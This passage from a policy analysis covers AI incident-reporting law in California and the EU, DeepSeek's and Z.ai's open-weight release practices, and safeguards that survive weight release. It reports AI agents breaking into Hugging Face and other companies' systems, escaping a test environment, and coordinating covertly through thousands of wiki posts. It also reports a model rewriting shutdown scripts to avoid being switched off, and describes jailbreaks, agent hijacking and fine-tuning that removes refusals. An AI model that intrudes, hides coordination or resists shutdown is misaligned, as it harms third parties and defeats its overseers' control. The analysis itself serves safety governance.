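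There is no public record of how long before publication OpenAI told the Commission, and no public answer on whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act did require a report but may not cover future incidents. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to two obstacles: the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and it ties the reporting duty to market access. The case for a duty is stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, took part. It would be much weaker if the prototype had acted alone, even though the prototype did most of the damage.

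Two later incidents show how uncertain the EU duty is in practice. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and, over two months, passed each other messages in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it. It also sent the Commission a formal report, but Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported the incident without undue delay.

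In the other case, known as RubyGems, OpenAI filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. According to the article, the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI therefore filed a report on an incident with no demonstrated harm, but not on one the AI Office was already following. Informal contact may keep the AI Office informed, but it doesn't guarantee a root-cause analysis.

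### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the act should "be amended to expand safeguards". Developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and protect their systems better throughout development. Constantin reports that the proposal covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

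The word "could" is the main improvement on SB 53, because a developer wouldn't have to wait for harm before reporting. A comparison with the incidents of 2026 shows that the definition is still narrow.

| Incident | SB 53 | EU AI Act | OpenAI's proposed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | not covered, according to the state | covered, according to Bastians and Herbosch; others disagree | covered |
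| Claude models hack three companies during tests | probably not covered | Anthropic told the Commission; duty unclear | probably covered |
| OpenAI's agents read secrets in OpenAI's own systems | probably not covered | unclear | not covered, because no third party was involved |
| OpenAI's agents take over a disused wiki | probably not covered | OpenAI filed a report; duty unclear | probably not covered, because they took nothing confidential |

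OpenAI's call for stronger security during development would address the break-in to its own systems by preventing such break-ins rather than reporting them. The wiki would still not be covered, although two months of secret coordination among agents is a useful warning even if they steal nothing.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the change. Fortune (2026) points out that stricter safeguards can be expensive, and OpenAI has said its own took "substantial engineering work". It has already paid for them, so it would lose little if the law made competitors pay too. This interest is a reason to examine the details of the change closely, but the gap in SB 53 exists regardless.

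OpenAI later backed four more California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would create a framework for independent safety assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors. These two bills are closer to the "verify" half of the Carnegie argument than anything in SB 53.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Neither has become law. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. No developer could do that for weights it had already published, which was also the problem with California's vetoed bill.

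### Objections to relying on reports

Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident apply only after someone is hurt, so they can't give early warning of that harm. Supporters of the narrow definition could argue that a broad one would send officials too many trivial reports, since models often misbehave in tests. The boundary is hard to set. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. California already has a definition in force, and could add escapes from test environments to it without first deciding where the boundary should lie in every other case.

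Governments may also lack the capacity to use the reports they receive. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but sets no deadline. OpenAI needed more than a month, with help from the security company CrowdStrike, to publish a technical account of the Hugging Face intrusion. A report after 15 days would have been incomplete, and the act allows developers to amend their reports later but doesn't require them to. The office probably won't receive many reports because there are so few frontier developers, but it will need people who can understand them. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California has to get right at the start. The AI Office's small evaluation unit has a similar problem.

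Confidentiality limits who gets the warning. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from its public records law. The yearly summaries don't make up for this. If the office reviews an incident in February 2027, it may not appear in a yearly summary until January 2028, and by then an open model may well have had the same capability for months. The combined figures may also reveal very little, because with only a handful of developers, any detail could identify the company involved.

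Some secrecy is justified because a public report on an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The law lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the federal government and to state agencies at any time, so a warning can reach officials quickly if someone decides to send it. Hospitals and software companies have no right to be told. They would benefit from a short public notice soon after each incident that leaves out the dangerous details.

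Mandatory reports might also discourage voluntary ones. Tim Laseter of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business argues that rules which unintentionally do this could leave governments and companies knowing less about new kinds of failure. His argument gets some support from what happened after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion: Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states told it to preserve documents. A company that sees this may disclose less next time unless the law requires it to report. But OpenAI's voluntary disclosure came five days after the victim had gone public, so it is weak evidence that companies report bad news unprompted.

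Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps, but late amendments to SB 53 removed its protection for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law for narrowing who is eligible. A contractor who helps run a test environment may see an escape before any manager does, but has less reason to report it without protection.

### What nobody reports about open models

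All of these duties assume that the developer can see what its model does, and with a closed model it usually can. OpenAI was able to reconstruct the Hugging Face intrusion because the models had run on its own machines and left records there. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent was attacking it, and its co-founder Clément Delangue guessed from the attack's sophistication that a leading laboratory was responsible. But the public learned which models had carried out the attack only when OpenAI disclosed it.

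If the same attack had come from an open-weight model on a criminal's rented servers, the developer would have had no records of it and nothing to report. Hugging Face could have told the Office of Emergency Services about the attack, since anyone may file a report, but might never have known which model was used. Hosting companies might have had some evidence, but SB 53 doesn't require them to look for it.

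California's yearly figures will therefore undercount incidents with open models, even if such incidents become common. Ten reports about closed models and none about open ones wouldn't show that open models are safer. As more people use open models, the total could fall only because fewer incidents happen where a developer can see them.

Governments can still learn about open-weight models before release, while the developer runs every copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI's proposed duty would apply to such an escape if the model could get into another company's systems and the developer met SB 53's thresholds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. Chinese developers may therefore already be sending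 their own government the kind of report that California wants, but SB 53 does not give California access to those reports.

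## Do safety practices spread from regulated developers to open-weight developers?

Obligations on closed developers would matter more if open-weight developers adopted the same safety practices. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights reduces the risk whether or not California or the EU can require it. In the second half of 2026, two leading Chinese developers moved in this direction. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August, and on 3 December DeepSeek published rules for which models it will release openly. EU law probably influenced DeepSeek's wording, but there is little evidence so far that foreign rules have changed what either company releases.

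### How a practice could spread

| Channel | How it would work | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied frameworks | A developer reads a competitor's safety framework and adopts parts of it | Similar structure or wording, even at companies with few customers in the regulated market |
| Shared standards and evaluators | The same organisations write standards for, or test, both kinds of developer | The same tests and risk categories in different countries |
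| Market access | A developer follows EU or Californian rules so that it can sell there | The companies with the most sales there change first, soon after enforcement starts |
| Customers' demands | Banks, hospitals and other users want test results before they adopt a model | Safety terms in contracts, and fuller documents for business products |
| Borrowed rules | A government copies foreign rules and applies them to its own companies | Open and closed developers change together when the domestic rule takes effect |

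Foreign enforcement directly affects the spread of safety practices only through market access. Developers can copy another company's safety framework as long as it has been published. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI were doing so well before the law existed.

Chinese developers had also made voluntary safety promises before either law applied to frontier models. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That December, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that closely resemble the Seoul ones, including promises to test for severe threats and be open about what their models can do. Anyone who credits the laws with a later change has to show that these promises wouldn't have produced it anyway.

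### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek's *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, a 12-page document on the company's website, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek approves its hosted service and the publication of weights separately, so it could sell access to a model without letting people download it.

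In each domain, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading closed models that outsiders can use. It then places the model in one of three tiers based on the result.

| Tier | Level of the new model in that domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without server-side filters, approval by the ethics committee |
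| L3 | level with or above the closed frontier | as for L2, and the analysis must find a documented safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company classifies a model separately in each domain, so a model with mediocre average scores could still be in L3 for cyberattacks.

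*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of DeepSeek's procedure. DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in a given release channel reduce the danger enough. For example, a model may be able to deceive people but not tend to do so. DeepSeek assesses the safeguards for open-weight releases by testing the models without its server-side filters. At L2, it must also consider a staged release and prioritize safeguards that still work after release.

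For each danger, DeepSeek records how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the release adds to existing risk. It also records the cumulative contribution, which is sensible because ten releases could each add very little to what people can already do but a lot together. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

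The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) adds that the committee invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate a model separate from those that release it. Still, the people who decide whether to publish a model all work for DeepSeek, which wants to publish it, and some of them built the model.

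Every new model card must confirm that DeepSeek has assessed the model under its policy, summarise the results and give the reasons for publishing. But ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and that DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders may therefore learn that a margin exists but not how large it is.

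### Applying the tiers to existing models

The choice of test can decide a model's tier under DeepSeek's policy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's scores for its model on two cyber tests, and they would put GLM-5.3 in different tiers. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well above the open-weight Kimi K3 (32.2%) and well below the closed Claude Mythos 5 (78.0%), which would put it in L2. On CyberGym, where a model has to find and confirm flaws, it scored 84.5% against 83.8% for Mythos 5, which would put it in L3. A committee that wanted to publish could give more weight to ExploitBench and reasonably argue that building attacks matters more than finding flaws.

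DeepSeek's own recent model wouldn't have needed committee approval under the new tiers. In November, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and the best closed models in all five areas tested (Concordia counts biology and chemistry separately), which puts it at L1 in each.

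The same assessment shows why L1 doesn't mean safe. In 40% of the relevant tests without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off, compared with 12% with guardrails. Concordia cautions that the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Concordia also found that determined attempts to get around the safeguards lowered safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. It concludes that weaker dangerous capabilities don't necessarily make a model less risky to deploy. DeepSeek's tiers, however, depend mainly on how capable other companies' models are. A competitor that publishes a more dangerous model therefore makes it easier for DeepSeek to publish one too, which is a problem with any rule tied to what other companies release.

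L3 may rarely apply, since open-weight models have usually been months behind the closed frontier. The policy is most likely to matter at L2, because a developer that wants to lead the open-weight rankings has to match or beat the strongest open model.

### Z.ai's two-week hold

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its security controls. It had trained the model in controlled environments to find software flaws. The model became better at building attacks than the company had intended, and its ExploitBench score was more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%.

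Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during the delay. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. It acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

The restriction covered only the weights. Z.ai sold access to the model from launch, both by subscription and through its API. While the full weights were still unavailable, it published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters compared with the full model's 753 billion. Flash's MIT licence lets anyone use and modify it with few conditions. Many people had used Flash on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own.

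Z.ai released the full weights on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement. It had announced a length of time but no standard the model had to meet, so it is hard to tell whether a bad test result would have stopped the release. The company may have found nothing alarming, or it may have fixed some problems and published on the planned day.

Two weeks is useful to a maintainer who gets a report on the first day and can fix the flaw quickly. But security researchers commonly allow 90 days before they publish a flaw, because many repairs take longer than two weeks and users then have to install them. With an open-weight lag of four to eight months, the hold gave defenders 6% to 12% more time.

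The closest precedent for Z.ai's hold is Anthropic's voluntary restriction of Claude Mythos Preview. The resemblance suggests that Z.ai followed a competitor's example rather than a law, so the obligations in SB 53 and the EU Act deserve little direct credit for the hold. Z.ai also followed that example only in part. Its hold expired after a fortnight, while Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of attacking software.

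### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

Most Chinese developers have published much less than DeepSeek now promises. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked for published safety results that it could match to a particular model. The review covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai.

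| Public safety information | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matched safety result only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some disclosure, but no matched result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

A test published three months after launch is too late to help the developer decide whether to release the model, though it can still help a hospital decide whether to use it. Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro 0813 would be in the second row. It appeared in late November, more than three months after the date in the model's name.

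The count is weak evidence about the most capable models because it gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship. It also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT, when safety tests of this kind were rare everywhere. Because it combines five years, it can't show whether practice improved after the EU's duties began in August 2025. Yearly figures would be much more useful. Some of the nine companies also keep some of their models closed, so the count doesn't measure open-weight releases alone.

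Companies may also test without publishing. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks, with no details of what it tested or when. DIGITIMES cited experts who think Chinese companies keep such results confidential because Beijing is alert to AI risks and bad news could damage market confidence, while American companies can use risk reports to reassure investors. If they are right, some of the 813 models without a disclosure may have been tested. But private tests give defenders no warning, and outsiders can't check whether the developer acted on the results.

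SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so there is no matching percentage for developers elsewhere. Some well-known American open-weight releases did include safety test results. Meta's technical paper on Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, reported tests of whether the model helped people carry out cyberattacks or plan chemical and biological attacks. In August 2025 OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, tested the altered version and published the findings. This is stricter than testing a model with its server-side filters removed, because it imitates what a determined attacker can do with the weights.

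These are flagship models from two large companies, and the share might also be low if every model Meta or Google has published were counted. Meta also ran its tests before SB 53 and the EU's obligations for model developers applied. American developers may publish more about safety partly because they are located in a regulated market, but their own policies and investors probably matter too.

### Where DeepSeek's wording comes from

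At first sight, the wording of DeepSeek's policy resembles that of the EU AI Act. The policy gives "systemic" and "frontier" as the usual terms for the risks it covers, then uses "systemic" throughout. The Act also uses "systemic", whereas California's law and most company policies use "frontier". IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy traces the risks to the models' "high-impact dual-use capabilities". The Act likewise defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities".

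A closer comparison shows that DeepSeek's policy has Chinese sources as well. One is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. Its first version, from July 2025, has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk and governing the process. It sets "red lines" (outcomes a developer must not allow) and "yellow lines" (early signs that safeguards should get stronger). ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework.

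| Part of DeepSeek's policy | Closest EU text | Closest Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| "Systemic risk" from "high-impact" capabilities | AI Act, nearly the same words | The framework's title uses "frontier" |
| Four risk domains | Code of Practice: the same four, plus radiological and nuclear risks | The framework's first version: cyber, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control |
| Red lines | Code: tiers of acceptable and unacceptable risk | The framework: the same term |
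| Safety margin | Code: required when deciding whether risk is acceptable | – |
| Ethics committee of at least seven | – | National rules on science and technology ethics from 2023: at least seven members, with a chair and vice-chairs |

The EU Code and the Chinese framework appeared in the same month with similar lists, so the four domains don't show where the policy came from. The committee is better evidence because its name and minimum size match China's 2023 rules on ethics review, which cover AI research among other fields, and nothing in the EU Code calls for such a body. DeepSeek seems to have combined a committee that Chinese rules already called for with European terms for risk.

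Concordia AI connects the Chinese and EU systems. It helped write the Chinese framework, and DeepSeek paid it to assess V4 Pro 0813. Concordia says that it designed the tests itself, that DeepSeek had no veto over the findings and that the fee didn't depend on them. In 2026, the EU's AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. An evaluator like this can carry methods between the EU and China without either adopting the other's law. The evidence is clearest for this channel, but it shows only that methods are shared, not that EU law caused DeepSeek to use them.

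### EU law, Beijing and the fear of a ban

DeepSeek's policy came a little over three months after the AI Office's first requests for information, which is consistent with EU law having influenced it. The policy is called a "summary", and under the EU Code, signatories should publish a summarised version of their safety framework where this helps to reduce systemic risk. DeepSeek hasn't signed the Code, but could still use such a document to show that it complies with the Act.

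Access to the European market explains the order in which companies acted less well. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy as China's first frontier risk policy made specifically for open weights. If market access were the main cause, Alibaba should have acted first, because it has far more to lose in Europe. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists earlier restrictions on DeepSeek's app in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea, but these concerned data handling, not dangerous capabilities.

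There is even less evidence that customers caused the change. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) presents Concordia's results as a concern for companies that run the model on their own machines, and a bank that reads them has good reason to ask for better safeguards. The article shows how safety tests could affect future sales, but it came out only three days before DeepSeek's policy and doesn't show that customers had already asked DeepSeek for better safeguards.

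The Chinese government has more power over DeepSeek than the EU does. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it could certainly stop companies from releasing weights, and must so far have judged the risk acceptable. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, which many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that Xi also asked for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control. On this reading, the government wants both open models and control, and hasn't decided how to balance them.

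Webster doesn't expect fear of dissidents to cause a ban. China already monitors its internet closely, the models come with some political censorship, and running the best ones at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. Others expected a change sooner. In July, Shen (2026) quoted the researcher Mark Witzke as saying that China might, like the United States, find the most capable models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

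On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. The draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), and wouldn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app or website. Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was letting models flow while making clear that it could stop them.

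That gave DeepSeek a strong reason to show that it could manage open releases itself. DeepSeek published its policy seven weeks after the draft controls and begins it by arguing that open weights help research, transparency and defence. A company that feared a general ban would want to offer the government a narrower alternative like L3, where only the most dangerous releases are at risk. Fear of American rules could have had a similar effect, since Axios reported in August that the Trump administration was considering how to regulate open models. DeepSeek has not publicly confirmed either motive.

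The example of other leading companies may also have prompted the policy. 刘 groups it with decisions at OpenAI, which said in November that it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and at Anthropic, which postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. These decisions came too late to have inspired a 12-page policy and a new committee on their own, but both companies had published frameworks years earlier.

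The evidence suggests that DeepSeek took much of its vocabulary from Europe, but that the threat of restrictions at home best explains why it acted when it did. The EU's contribution still has some value because, if its terms become common, regulators in different countries can compare test results more easily, and DeepSeek will find it harder to claim that it never considered the dangers.

### Has any release decision changed?

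Adopting a policy reduces risk only if the developer then does something it wouldn't otherwise have done. By that standard, Z.ai's two-week hold is a stronger case than DeepSeek's policy, even though no published framework backed the hold. The hold delayed a release, while DeepSeek's policy is too new to have been tested publicly, and V4 Pro 0813 wouldn't have gone to the committee under it.

The 2024 commitments are a reason for caution. Seventeen Chinese companies promised to test their models and be open about their capabilities, but almost two years later SemiAnalysis could match safety results to only a few dozen releases. DeepSeek's policy is more specific, so anyone can check whether the next model card contains the promised statement and test results. But 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests, and neither California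 nor the EU can easily punish DeepSeek for breaking its own policy.

The clearest sign of a real change would be DeepSeek offering a model through its own service but withholding its weights, for a safety reason that outsiders can examine. A longer delay before release or the removal of a dangerous capability would also count. Any of these would be expensive. As Webster explains, Chinese developers have too few advanced chips to both serve all their users and train new models, and open release lets other people supply the computing power. If DeepSeek withheld the weights of its best model, it would have to meet all the demand for that model with its own chips or turn customers away.

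## Which safeguards still work once the weights are public?

A developer that publishes its weights needs safeguards that work when other people run the model on their own computers. The case for frontier duties is stronger if closed developers build such safeguards, because open-weight developers may be able to copy them. Copying safeguards is one way to raise d, the share of harm that lessons from closed models still prevent after open models catch up.

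Much of a closed model's protection comes from access safeguards, which run on the developer's servers. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them and can change them. Closed developers also have tests for dangerous abilities, and these tests work on any model.

### Protections that stay on the server

Many closed models have a filter, a separate program that checks each request before it reaches the model, or each answer before it reaches the user, and blocks the dangerous ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) leave filters out of their list of safeguards specific to open weights in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* because any user can switch them off. Account checks and monitoring work only while the model runs on the developer's server.

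Developers also can't withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its gpt-oss models, for which Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

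Access safeguards can be bypassed too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a closed developer can fix such a weakness for every user at once.

Filters still work when whoever runs the model wants them. Mistral AI has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank that runs an open model for its customers has good reason to install such a filter. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, who thinks safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including the permissions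 an AI agent receives. These protections help against accidents and careless users, but a criminal running his own copy of the model will leave them out.

### Why refusals don't last

Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, so its effects remain in the downloaded model. But developers add this behavior late in training, and further training can remove it without removing the model's underlying knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that when OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss, refusals of unsafe prompts fell to almost zero and the model kept its general abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

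Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users damaged a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change.

A refusal still stops someone who uses the model as published and lacks the skill or patience to alter it, so it matters how often unaltered open models refuse.

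### What government testers found

In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request looked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when working as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into an attack, in runs of up to 300 messages. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

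CAISI ran the American models with their server-side filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, since that is how the public would use each. The gap therefore reflects access safeguards as well as differences in training. CAISI also calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried only prompts and didn't alter the weights.

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on its own offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. UK AISI and CAISI reported similar results to GLM-5.2's for Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations in their tests.

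Defenders also build working attacks to prove that a flaw is serious, so it is hard to say how often a model should refuse such work. A closed developer can check who is asking and allow only approved security teams to use the model for it. With published weights, every user gets the same model, so the developer has to choose between helping both attackers and defenders and helping neither.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something like an email so that another person's AI agent carries them out. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI used hijacked GLM-5.2, although attacks that CAISI developed specially succeeded sooner against it than against American closed models. This safeguard protects the person running the model, who would gain nothing by training it away. Closed developers' work on hijacking should therefore transfer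 well to open models.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals cannot reveal a dangerous fact that the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched the documents for terms common in research relevant to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training did.

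The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biology in question and about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models in which the researchers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, so filtering also protects against well-meaning users removing the safeguard by accident.

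Ten thousand steps cover 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of what the models were trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would now cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable texts and the skill to use them. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, it would still be under $10,000 for a model a hundred times larger. Finding the texts may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how big. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the Deep Ignorance models and found that filtering's measured advantage can disappear or reverse under different test conditions.

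Maiwald and colleagues, many of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and their developers typically publish the weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

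Unfiltered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins as they got larger. Filtered models gained only 36% as much (with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%), but they gained 99% as much on other proteins. So the filter mostly affected viral proteins, as intended, and it made more difference in larger models. But about $80 of computing time restored the lost performance even in the largest model.

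Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given the relevant passage, and many AI agents can search the web for such passages. The researchers point out that the model may add little in these cases, because the person could have searched too.

Filtering training data works much better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it can work for whole fields of science, but not for behaviour such as toxicity or for niche topics. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and cut several other biology datasets roughly in half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. A developer can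 therefore filter its data with little benefit. Stricter filtering might still work in a leading model, since halving some datasets is a much weaker measure than the Deep Ignorance filter.

Cybersecurity may be the hardest case for filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Government testers found that open models' safeguards allowed serious offensive cyber work. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on problems such as how to improve a model's defensive skills while barely improving its offensive ones.

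### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make the weights hard to retrain. They apply most of their methods after the main training run, to remove a model's knowledge of a subject or its ability to use that knowledge. The inventors often report that these methods withstand retraining on thousands of examples or more. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

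These methods can still add protection when combined with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous material. Models with both safeguards were much worse at using dangerous passages that a user supplied with a question, but no combination withstood every attack.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) intervened during the main training run instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

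| Model size (parameters) | Text needed after filtering alone | Text needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

Suppression barely reduced the models' general ability, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the largest model's training data, and every model eventually caught up. (These amounts aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, which used larger models and a different measure of recovery.) Glarou and Jaggi caution that the trend may not hold for larger models or for truly dangerous subjects. Leading open-weight models are hundreds of times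 larger than the largest one they tested.

### Testing the version an attacker could make

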